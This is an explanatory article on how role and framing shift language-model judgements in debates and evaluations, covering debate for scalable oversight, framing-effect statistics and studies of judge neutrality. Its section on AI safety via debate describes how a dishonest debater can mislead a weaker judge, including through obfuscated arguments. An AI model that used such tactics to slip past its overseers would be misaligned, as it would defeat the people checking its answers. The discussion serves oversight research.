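# How role and framing change a language model's judgements in debates and evaluations

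## The roles a language model can play in a debate or an evaluation

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Most people know these models as chatbots that answer questions, but researchers and companies also use them to argue for a position or evaluate work. A model may write the case for one side of a dispute, pick the better of two essays, or mark a piece of code out of ten. Its conclusions can change with its role. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, questions on which people disagree. The models often called a question debatable when asked directly, but then picked a winner when they had to compare two answers to it.

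A model's role is the part a prompt gives it, such as answerer, debater or judge. Framing is a broader term for any way of presenting a task that does not change the evidence or the correct answer. Before asking whether a role or framing distorts a model's judgement, we need to know what information the model receives in each role and what output it must produce.

### Prompts and turns

A prompt is the text a model receives before it writes anything. In a chat system, the prompt is a conversation divided into messages, each labelled with its source. A user turn contains what the person wrote, and an assistant turn contains the model's reply. Many systems start the conversation with a system message, which contains instructions for how the model should behave.

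Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company that maintains widely used software for open models, explains that a chat model, like other models of its type, continues a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software converts the list of messages into this sequence, marks where each turn begins and ends, and usually adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that final marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. The markers are conventions that a model learns in training, and they differ even between two chat models built on the same base model.

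Training shapes how a model responds to role markers and instructions, but only the prompt indicates whether it is currently a debater or a judge, and who wrote each sentence it processes. The labels in the prompt can also be false. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, defines assistant messages as text sampled from the model, but notes that developers can send "assistant" messages that the model never generated. It describes the user role as covering input from end users and any other data that someone wants to give the model, so a debate transcript can sit in a user turn although no user wrote it. An experimenter can also move a paragraph from a user turn to an assistant turn, which presents it as the model's own earlier statement. OpenAI may also add system messages that the developer does not know about, so the person who wrote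 the prompt may not have seen all of it.

### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest role is the answerer, which receives a question, perhaps with a list of permitted replies, and returns an answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses this arrangement as its baseline.

A debater receives a question, an answer to defend and the transcript so far, and returns an argument. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, each with the goal of winning. At the start of each round, both get nearly identical prompts with the rules, their assigned answer and the arguments from earlier rounds. They write their arguments at the same time, in at most 150 words each, and can also write out reasoning that neither the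 opponent nor the judge can see. The judge then reads the transcript and is instructed to choose the correct answer.

In a consultancy, one model, the consultant, tries to persuade a judge of an assigned answer without facing an opponent. The judge may question the consultant between rounds. Khan and colleagues allow the consultant 300 words per argument, so that the judge reads as much text as in a debate, and they run every question twice, once with the consultant defending the correct answer and once the wrong one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

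A language model can also judge answers outside a debate. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two formats that most later work uses. A pairwise judge receives a question and two answers, and returns the better one or a tie. A pointwise judge receives a question and a single answer, and returns a score. Pairwise judging is harder to scale because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems (ten systems make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950). Pointwise scores may miss small differences between two answers, and are more likely than pairwise results to change when the judge model is replaced. Either kind of judge can also receive a reference solution to check the answers against.

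The table shows the same question worded for each role a model can play. The question is whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections, one of several that Radharapu and colleagues mention as having mixed scientific results. The wordings are invented, but they follow the set-ups above.

| Role | How the question reaches the model | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Answerer | "Does cranberry juice help prevent urinary tract infections? Reply yes, no or debatable." | One of the three replies |
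| Debater | "The question is whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections. You defend yes; your opponent defends no. Here is the debate so far. Write your next argument." | An argument for yes |
| Consultant | "The question is whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections. Persuade the judge that the answer is yes, and reply to the judge's questions." | An argument for yes, then replies |
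| Judge of a debate | "Two debaters disagree on whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections. Read the transcript and choose the correct answer." | Yes or no |
| Pairwise judge | "A user asked whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections. Here are answers A and B. Which is better, or is it a tie?" | A, B or tie |
| Pointwise judge | "A user asked whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections. Score this answer from 0 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth." | A number |

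Every row of the table has the same question and the same facts about cranberry juice, and the experimenter can also use the same model throughout. Almost everything else varies. In two of the six rows, the model is not asked for a verdict, and in the last two it is asked to judge the quality of an answer rather than whether cranberry juice works.

Some experiments let the model choose its side. In the open debate of Kenton and colleagues, one debater argues for the answer the model gives when asked the question directly, and the other argues for the opposite answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, go further by having one model propose a solution and a critic give its own verdict on it, rather than argue an assigned side. They chose this design because, they argue, a consultant told to defend an answer it would not have given is an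 artificially weak baseline, which makes debate look better than it should.

The word "debate" covers different setups. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 151 approaches that use the name and found a judge in only 38.4% of them. In many of the others, several copies of a model try to reach a better answer by exchanging answers and revising them until they agree or vote. Debate for supervision has opposing sides and a judge who decides from the transcript.

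### Why anyone would put a model in the judge's seat

The most obvious reason to use a language model as a judge is that human evaluation is slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. Developers now use model judges to rank systems and to supply rewards in training, where the judge's ratings determine which kinds of answer the trained model will produce more of. Errors in those ratings therefore affect the trained model's behaviour. Elasky and colleagues observe that passing a wrong answer does more harm than failing a right one, because it teaches the trained model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas failing a right answer only withholds a reward.

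Another reason, older and more ambitious, is to help people supervise a system that knows more than they do. People can't reward right answers if they can't tell which answers are right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written before language models could argue well, proposed training two agents against each other in a zero-sum game. Both agents see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true, useful information.

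"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need a full list of the merits of every destination, because each debater has a motive to bring up whatever the other left out. The debate follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, but if both debaters argue well, that path is evidence about the whole tree.

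All this rests on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. An example from arithmetic shows why one might believe it. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and the judge can only add, subtract and test one number for primality. Alice must also say how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false, and Bob names that half. Alice splits that half in the same way, which again leaves her with a false count for at least one part, and Bob only has to name that part. After about thirty rounds, one number is left, which the judge can test.

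The general version uses complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory a problem needs. Let H be a judge who can carry out only quick checks. Alone, H can settle a question q only if a quick check, H(q), can answer it. If one agent may offer a piece of evidence x, H can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which covers every problem whose solutions are easy to check. If an opponent may then answer with any y, H can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues show that if both agents play perfectly and the number of turns grows moderately with the size of the question, H can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

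They present this as an analogy and say that whether the central claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits and no language. A judge that saw six random pixels of an image named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of images. Without that commitment the figure was 74.4%, so a good part of the honest player's advantage came from preventing the liar from switching digits.

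The prime-number example also shows a weakness in the claim. Bob can point to the false half only if he knows the true counts, and finding them may take an enormous amount of work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the original framework assumed an honest debater that could run exponentially many steps of computation. It presents protocols in which the honest side needs far fewer steps, even against a dishonest side with no such limit. Obfuscated arguments, which are long chains of reasoning with a flaw somewhere inside, raise a harder objection. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an honest opponent may do no better than guess where the flaw is, and so has nothing definite to show the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) concludes that in the worst case a judge can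 rule only when one side has proved its point, since an opponent's failure to refute an argument no longer counts in the argument's favour.

Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might believe whatever they want to hear, and that if one debater opens with a falsehood the judge already accepts, the other may be unable to correct the judge. The same worry applies when the judge is a language model with its own position on the question. In their scheme, unlike in most later experiments, debaters choose what to argue and may even give the same answer, so the rules don't force anyone to lie. Khan and colleagues assign the sides, and one debater always has to defend a wrong answer. Their debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, which supports the central claim for questions about a short story that the judge could not read.

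### Three things a changed verdict can mean

Suppose a model calls the cranberry question debatable when answering it, but sides with "yes" when acting as a judge. The judging role may have caused the difference, but we first need to rule out two more mundane explanations.

One reason a model's output may not reflect its own view of a question is that its role asked for something else. This is clearest for a debater, whose argument for "yes" shows only that it followed instructions. The mismatch is less visible with a pairwise judge, which is asked which answer is better. A model can, without contradiction, treat the question as open and still prefer the answer that argues "yes" because it is clearer and better supported. Equal scores are just as ambiguous. Radharapu and colleagues count them as neutrality, alongside ties and replies of "debatable", but when they read the transcripts they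 found that models often declared a tie because both sides had argued well, which is a judgement about the writing.

A judge may also change its verdict because it has new evidence. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, the judge cannot see the story that the questions are about, but the debaters can quote from it, and software confirms that the quotations are genuine. A judge that changes its verdict after reading these quotations has gained information about the story. Debate is meant to inform the judge in this way. In *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Zachary Kenton tells Quanta Magazine that debate should beat simpler methods because the judge sees both sides and so should be better informed.

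New material in a prompt can also mislead a model. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary mathematics problem that GPT-4 solved when given the problem alone but misjudged when asked to grade two answers to it. In a small test of ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. Grading changed both the model's role and its material, because the grading prompt contained faulty working that the plain question did not. Comparing the two prompts therefore cannot show whether the role or the faulty working caused the error. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the same comparison would have this problem with any model.

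A change in a model's judgement is a framing effect only if presentation alone caused it. The question, the wording of the arguments and the kind of verdict requested must stay the same, while the answers appear in a different order, for example, or a paragraph moves from a user turn to an assistant turn. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred an answer by GPT-3.5 when it came first, but preferred the rival answer, by a model named Vicuna, when the two were swapped. The change must also be larger than the variation between runs of the same prompt.

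Framing and new evidence can overlap. If the argument for "no" is labelled as written by a urologist, a reader has some reason to give it more weight, and a model that does the same isn't obviously wrong. Even the label "you wrote this earlier" could be weak evidence for a model whose earlier answers are usually right. Whether a label counts as framing therefore depends on what a careful reader could learn from it about whether the claim is true, and an experimenter has to decide this for each label before interpreting the result.

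## How a framing effect is measured

An experimenter who decides that a label carries no evidence still has to show that it changes verdicts. In an invented experiment, used as the example throughout, a model judge receives 200 factual claims, 100 true and 100 false, and replies "right" or "wrong" to each. One prompt introduces the claim with "I think that" and the other with "Someone thinks that". The experiment tests whether the judge accepts more claims when the person asking seems to believe them.

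### The matched design

The experimenter first fixes the items, here the 200 claims, before seeing any verdicts. The experimenter then writes two prompts that differ in one feature and keeps everything else the same, including the wording of the claim, the permitted replies, and the model's version and settings. The judge receives each claim under both prompts, in separate conversations so that the first verdict can't influence the second. Finally, the experimenter compares the two verdicts on each claim.

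The same claims are tested under each framing because some claims are easier to believe than others. If one batch of claims began with "I think that" and a different batch with "Someone thinks that", a gap between the results could simply reflect the claims in each batch. *Context Over Content* (2026), which varies what safety judges are told about the consequences of their verdicts, uses this matched design for the same reason and describes each item as its own control.

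It is hard to change only one feature of a prompt. The word "someone" shows that the belief isn't the user's, but it may also sound dismissive. Researchers can address this by testing several pairs of wordings, such as "My view is that" versus "My neighbour's view is that". If only one pair shifts the verdicts, the cause is probably something about those words. But the variants should stay close to the original. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tests a prompt's stability with typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms, and treats a restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument.

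A judge that compares two answers should see every pair in both orders, and the experimenter should translate each "A" or "B" back into the answer it stood for. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, 60 pairs of answers that met the same list of requirements in different words. The judge named a winner every time, and in 58 of the 60 pairs it chose the same position in both orders. With only one order, these choices would have looked like firm preferences between the answers. Testing each framing in both orders also lets the experimenter compare the effects of framing and position. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), a test of Google's Gemma 4, the framing of a text's source had about four times the effect of the text's position.

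Length needs similar care, because judges can favour a longer answer whatever it contains. Usami and colleagues therefore limited their main test to pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 20 words and no more than 25%. The frames should also match in length. If one prompt has an extra sentence about who made the claim, the other needs a neutral sentence of about the same length.

Both conditions must also allow the same replies. If a judge may answer "tie" under one frame but has to pick a winner under the other, its verdicts will differ for that reason alone. Even advice about when to declare a tie has large effects. Under the ordinary prompt, Qwen2.5-32B named a winner in 26% of its judgements on equally good answers. A stricter prompt reduced this to zero but also made the judge miss real differences. The judge chose an answer that met one extra requirement only 50% of the time,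 down from 94%, and the additional misses were ties.

Another check is to include a change that should alter the verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe", so the judges were following the policy. But moving the policy's exceptions to a different place without changing its meaning still raised the flip rate by 6 to 9 points.

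### Flip rate, direction and McNemar's test

Suppose the invented experiment gives these results:

| | "Someone thinks that": right | "Someone thinks that": wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **"I think that": right** | 104 | 22 |
| **"I think that": wrong** | 6 | 68 |

The judge gave the same verdict under both prompts for 172 claims and different verdicts for 28. Let N be the number of claims, a the number that the judge accepted only under "I think that", and b the number that it accepted only under "Someone thinks that". Then:

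- Flip rate = (a + b) / N = 28/200 = 14%
- Directional shift = (a − b) / N = 16/200 = 8 percentage points
- McNemar's statistic = (a − b)² / (a + b) = 256/28, or about 9.1

McNemar's test uses only the 28 claims whose verdicts differ, known as discordant pairs. If the frame made no difference, each verdict would be equally likely to change in either direction, and we would expect a split near 14 to 14. The usual cut-off for the test statistic is 3.84, which chance alone would exceed about one time in twenty. The result here is 9.1, well above the cut-off. An exact calculation, which is safer when the numbers are small, puts the probability of a split at least as lopsided as 22 to 6 at about four in a thousand if the frame had no effect.

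The 172 unchanged claims contribute nothing to the test, so a large experiment can provide very little evidence. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared model judges with human ones, and some of its comparisons had only five discordant pairs. Even when all five went the same way, the result was not significant, because chance alone would produce that agreement one time in sixteen.

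*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest directional shift that the test would detect four times out of five, which is about 2.8 × √(flip rate / N). For the invented experiment this comes to 7.4 points, slightly less than the 8 points observed. If only 4% of verdicts had differed, the smallest detectable shift would have been 4 points. An experimenter who finds no significant shift should therefore report the smallest shift the experiment could have reliably detected.

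McNemar's test measures only the change in the total number of acceptances, so it misses a framing effect that flips equal numbers of verdicts in each direction. If "I think that" makes the judge accept 14 more medical claims and reject 14 more historical ones, 28 verdicts change and the flip rate is still 14%, but a − b is zero, and so is the statistic. To find such an effect, the experimenter has to test the topics separately or compare the flip rate with the judge's ordinary variation.

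Ties cause another difficulty, because McNemar's test allows only two outcomes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) therefore marks each verdict as correct or incorrect against a human label. If the human label is answer A, a change in verdict from B to a tie is not counted, because both verdicts are incorrect. Reports should therefore include the full table of verdicts with the test.

### How many verdicts change when the prompt does not

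Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a judge may give different verdicts on the same prompt. Suppose that sending the "Someone thinks that" prompt twice flips 8% of the verdicts, and that sending the "I think that" prompt twice also flips 8%. The 14% flip rate is then 6 percentage points higher than the rate from randomness alone.

Those 6 points are easy to misread. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, worked out what they mean. For one claim, let p be the chance of the verdict "right" under one frame and q the chance under the other. Two runs of the first prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which can be rearranged as

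[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] / 2 + (p − q)².

The expected flip rate is thus the average noise of the two conditions plus the square of the effect. A frame that raises the chance of "right" by 10 percentage points on every claim adds only one percentage point to the flip rate. So a flip rate no higher than the noise is poor evidence that a frame does nothing, and the directional test is better at finding small, consistent effects.

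In the invented experiment, the 6 points by which the flip rate exceeded the noise are the average squared shift. The frame could have produced them by raising the chance of "right" by 75 points on about 21 claims and leaving the rest unchanged, which would also explain the directional shift of 8 points. If it had raised the chance by 8 points on every claim, the directional shift would have been the same, but the flip rate would have exceeded the noise by less than one point.

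The amount of noise depends on the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, at the default temperature (temperature is the setting that controls randomness). On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the most common verdict. The instability was concentrated in a minority of questions. Each judge had eight questions on which more than 20% of runs differed from the majority, and eight or more on which all 50 runs agreed. At temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most likely word, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

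Two details affect how these figures compare with others. Yagubyan's "flip rate" is the share of runs that depart from the majority verdict, which is smaller than the chance that two runs disagree. If 14% of the runs on a question depart from the majority and no run ends in a tie, two runs will disagree about 24% of the time. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs in the main experiment, so some of the apparent noise may come from a preference for one position.

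Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, kept the order fixed and ran newer judges ten times per comparison at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, two runs disagreed in 0.13% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari suspects that the remaining variation comes from how cloud services batch and route requests, but did not test this. None of these models is among the strongest at the end of 2026, and a noise figure from one task wouldn't transfer to another. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a simulated clinical assistant on a service identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, at default settings, 8.7% of repeated decisions disagreed.

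Yagubyan also tested a change of wording, using two prompts that asked for the same judgement. One opened with "You are an impartial judge", while the other asked for a fair evaluator and added step-by-step instructions. Each judge saw ten questions 20 times under each prompt, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. Yagubyan estimates that a majority of 20 runs matches a majority of 50 about 97% of the time, so noise could explain perhaps one of the five changes. However, the added instructions changed more than the wording, and 20 pairs are too few to give a reliable rate.

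In a much larger study, *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) put 880 items to 25 judges. Each judge saw each item four times, twice with one wording of the instruction and twice with another. The effect of rewording is how much lower a judge's agreement with itself is between different wordings than between identical prompts. This drop averaged 18.1 points when the judge rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, 5.7 points when it ruled on whether a statement was true, 4.5 points when it chose the better response, and 3.4 points when it chose the more relevant passage. Much of the difference between tasks comes from the scale. When the analysis reduced the five ratings to "high" and "low", the average drop for coherence fell to 7.4 points.

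Some recent models did better, though not on every task. Rewording lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's score by 1.6 points on true-or-false rulings and 6.2 on coherence, and Claude Opus 4.7's by 3.0 and 18.0. Once the similarity of models from the same company was taken into account, the average drop was demonstrably above 2 points only for coherence and the true-or-false rulings.

A noisy judge can seem less sensitive to wording than it is. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside software for AI agents instead of calling it directly, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured effect of rewording fell from 20.6 points to 12.4. This is partly because the formula squares the change in the chance of a "right" verdict. If a judge never varies, a rewording that changes its verdict to "right" moves that chance from 0 to 1 and adds a full flip. If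 the judge is nearly random, the same rewording might move the chance from 0.45 to 0.55 and add only a hundredth of a flip. An experiment should therefore use the same settings that the judge will have in practice.

### Sensitivity and threshold

So far, the invented experiment shows only that the judge accepts more claims under "I think that". To tell whether it has become worse at judging them, we need the correct answers. *Jagged Judges* (2026) distinguishes corrective flips, which turn a wrong verdict into a right one, from corrupting flips, which turn a right verdict into a wrong one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, goes further and separates a judge's ability from its readiness to say "right".

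Let H be the rate at which the judge says "right" to true claims, and F the rate at which it says "right" to false ones. Then:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Threshold: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The theory assumes each claim gives the judge some evidence for "right", and that the amounts for true and false claims form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The judge says "right" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A positive c means the judge is biased against saying "right", and a negative c means it is biased towards saying it.

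The 16 extra acceptances in the invented experiment could have come about in several ways:

| Condition | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone thinks that" | 0.80 | 0.30 | 75% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| "I think that", if 7 of the 16 are true claims and 9 false | 0.87 | 0.39 | 74% | 1.41 | −0.42 |
| "I think that", if all 16 are false claims | 0.80 | 0.46 | 67% | 0.94 | −0.37 |
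| "I think that", if all 16 are true claims | 0.96 | 0.30 | 83% | 2.28 | −0.61 |

All three versions of "I think that" have the same flip rate, directional shift and McNemar statistic. If the extra acceptances are spread over true and false claims, sensitivity hardly changes, and the judge has only lowered its threshold for accepting a claim. Accuracy also barely changes, so reporting accuracy alone would miss the effect. If the extra acceptances are all of false claims, the judge has become worse at telling true claims from false ones.

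Accuracy can also fall when sensitivity does not. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five judges to accept or reject an assistant's recommendations, such as a restaurant that had to meet several requirements. The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same, but some prompts added an account of how carefully the assistant had checked its work. When the reviews had no labels showing which restaurant they described, a detailed account lowered accuracy from 80% to 70%. Sensitivity did not fall (d′ was 2.42 without the account and 2.66 with it), but the judges became more reluctant to accept. With "accept" treated as "right", c rose from 0.94 to 1.59. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 shifted much less than the three open-weight models.

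The measured threshold also includes any bias toward a particular word. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether using a tool was a wise choice in a given situation, and then whether it was a mistake, so that "No" meant approval. Of the 16 models tested this way, four had seemed reluctant to approve mainly because they were biased toward the word "No". The other twelve were still reluctant after the correction for this bias. The equivalent control in the invented experiment would be to ask both "Is this claim right?" and "Is this claim wrong?".

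Two problems can distort these measures. If a judge accepts every true claim, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite, so researchers usually add a small constant to each count, as Chen and colleagues do. The two bell curves may also have different widths. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory that allows for unequal widths, but it requires the judge's confidence in each verdict as well as the verdict.

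### Replacing the judge, and replies that software cannot read

A framing experiment has to keep the same judge model throughout, because a new model can change the verdicts on its own. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) used the matched design to study this effect. The study held the answers fixed and replaced the judge, moving up through four sizes of Qwen3 (from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters) and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. Each comparison was an exact McNemar test on the items for which both judges had given a readable verdict, with a stricter cut-off to allow for chance findings across the 18 tests.

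Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size made a reliable difference on two of the three sets of paired answers. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, it raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. No other upgrade, including those between MiniMax releases, made a reliable difference. Better judges were less sensitive to order, but even M2.7, the newest MiniMax release in the test, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. That figure includes any verdicts that would have changed if the comparison had been repeated in the same order.

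The largest changes came from an experiment in which two judges exchanged rebuttals for up to three rounds. Pairing the smallest Qwen3 model with the much stronger GLM-5.1 raised accuracy by 31.7 points between the first round and the final decision. Yang and colleagues argue that their records cannot show that the discussion caused this gain. When the software could not find a verdict in a reply, it recorded "A" in the first round and kept the previous verdict in later rounds. It did not save the original replies or record which ones had failed.

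If a weak judge's first reply is unreadable, the software enters "A", which will be correct about half the time if the right answers are evenly split between the two positions. If the judge then gives the correct answer in a readable form in the next round, accuracy rises, even though the judge may have favoured that answer from the start. Without a log of the unreadable replies, nobody can tell how much of the 31.7 points arose this way.

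Unreadable replies can be common even with strong models. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, which gave the judge very little room to reason, the software could not extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies, mostly because they reached the length limit. Requiring the judge to fill in a fixed form brought the failures close to zero. Usami and colleagues record invalid replies as a separate outcome and do not evaluate a judge if more than 1% of its replies are invalid. In the invented experiment, 16 unreadable replies under "Someone thinks that" could account for the whole directional shift, if the software recorded each as "wrong" when the judge had meant to accept the claim.

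## The same question answered, judged and debated

An experiment on roles can rarely change just one phrase of the prompt, because answering, judging and debating need different prompts. Radharapu and colleagues tested five models in each role on about 900 questions that divide people. The models were much less neutral when judging than when answering. The researchers conclude that training models to give balanced answers may create only a facade of neutrality, but their figures support a narrower conclusion.

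### Ten sets of contested questions

The questions come from ten datasets, most contributing 100 questions each. They cover matters of taste (is live music more enjoyable than recorded music?), political controversies, questions with conflicting evidence on web pages, unsolved questions such as whether there are parallel universes, and rules of etiquette, both general and specific to one country. Two sets contain moral problems, one with hypothetical dilemmas and the other with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Another set contains stories, each followed by a question about whether someone caused the outcome. The last set tests how a reader handles ambiguous language. Each item has the beginning and end of a very short story, and the reader chooses which of two events connects them.

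For sets where earlier researchers had recorded how people voted, Radharapu and colleagues kept a dilemma, a causal story or a story-linking question only if at most 70% of people had chosen the same answer. A 70–30 split is fairly close to even when measured by entropy, which shows how divided the votes are. Entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of votes for one answer. It equals 1 for an even split, 0.88 for a 70–30 split, and 0 when everyone agrees.

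Five of the sets had no votes, so the study relied on descriptions of their questions as unsolved, controversial, subjective or dependent on culture. Radharapu and colleagues concede that people may disagree about whether a particular question is open, and give the example of whether Adam and Eve were historical figures. A model that answers "no" has taken a side but isn't clearly wrong.

### What counted as neutral

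The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. All are old by late-2026 standards.

In the answerer role, the model could reason before replying, and its prompt included a neutral option such as "debatable" or "both". Its neutrality rate is the share of questions on which it chose that option.

For the judging roles, other copies of the same model first wrote an essay of up to 100 words for each side, and another copy criticised the drafts so that neither essay conceded the point. The pairwise judge compared the two essays three times, and its neutrality rate is the share of comparisons that ended in a tie. The pointwise judge scored each essay separately out of ten, also three times, and counted as neutral when the two scores were equal.

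In the debate, two copies of the model defended opposite answers over three rounds: opening arguments, rebuttals, and closing arguments made after reading the whole exchange. A third copy read the transcript in both orders and named a winner or a tie each time. The neutrality rate is again the share of ties, averaged over the two orders.

The table shows each model's neutrality rate as a percentage, averaged over the ten datasets with equal weight.

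| Model | Answerer | Pairwise judge | Pointwise judge | Judge of a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61 | 6 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 11 | 33 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 0.3 | 38 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 0.4 | 29 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 88 | 13 | 33 | 38 |

Models were neutral less often as pairwise judges than as answerers in all 50 combinations of model and dataset. They were also neutral less often as judges of debates than as answerers in 46 of the 50, and the four exceptions all involve Llama models. On the story-linking questions, the 8B Llama model went from 10% neutral as an answerer to 59% as a judge of debates, and the 70B model went from 8% to 23%. The 8B model also became more neutral on the Reddit posts and on customs specific to a country.

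Pointwise judging gives less consistent results. Claude 3.5 Haiku's average neutrality is the same whether it answers or judges pointwise, but only because large changes cancel out. When it judged, its neutrality fell from 90% to 18% on political controversies and rose from 17% to 82% on the story-linking questions. Radharapu and colleagues write that all the models became more neutral on story-linking when they judged pointwise, but their appendix shows a rise for four of them and a fall from 86% to 32% for Mistral 7B.

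The scoring scale could explain much of this. The judges gave most essays high marks, and the winning side scored on average only about 1.1 points more than the losing side. A judge that picked at random among three scores would give two essays the same score a third of the time, and four of the five models did so between 29% and 38% of the time on average. Llama 3.1 8B gave both essays the same score between 23% and 34% of the time on every dataset, although its rate of neutral answers ranged from 10% to 96% when it answered the questions itself. If judges give identical scores about 30% of the time whatever the question, pointwise judging will look less neutral than answering on politics and more neutral on story-linking, even if the model considers the question equally open in both roles.

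### Changing the debaters, and comparing the judge with people

Radharapu and colleagues also had each model judge debates between other models. Its neutrality rate, the share of debates it called a tie, hardly changed whether the debaters were larger or smaller than the judge. This shows that readiness to call a tie depends mainly on the judge. They infer that a judge keeps its initial stance however persuasive the transcript is, but the rate doesn't measure who won. A judge could call a tie in 30% of debates regardless of the debaters and still reverse all its other verdicts. The judge also matters on questions with known answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's, though the fall could be chance.

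For the moral, causal and story-linking questions, Radharapu and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with the human votes. They scored each side 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged the scores over the runs, and treated the result as the model's distribution of opinion. They measured its distance from the human distribution with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and, measured in bits, 1 when they don't overlap. Pointwise judges were closer to the human votes than pairwise judges, and the more consistently a judge picked the same side, the further it was from those votes.

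The study's design nearly guarantees this result. Suppose people split 60–40 on a question. A judge that picks the majority side in all three runs has a divergence of 0.24, while one that declares three ties has a divergence of less than 0.01. Because the study selected questions on which people divide, a judge that declares ties is almost certain to look human. One person answering the same question three times would probably choose the same side each time, and would then score as badly as the model. The comparison is good evidence that one judge can't stand in for a crowd, which matters when developers replace a pool of human raters with a single model, but it isn't evidence that the judge reasons differently from a person.

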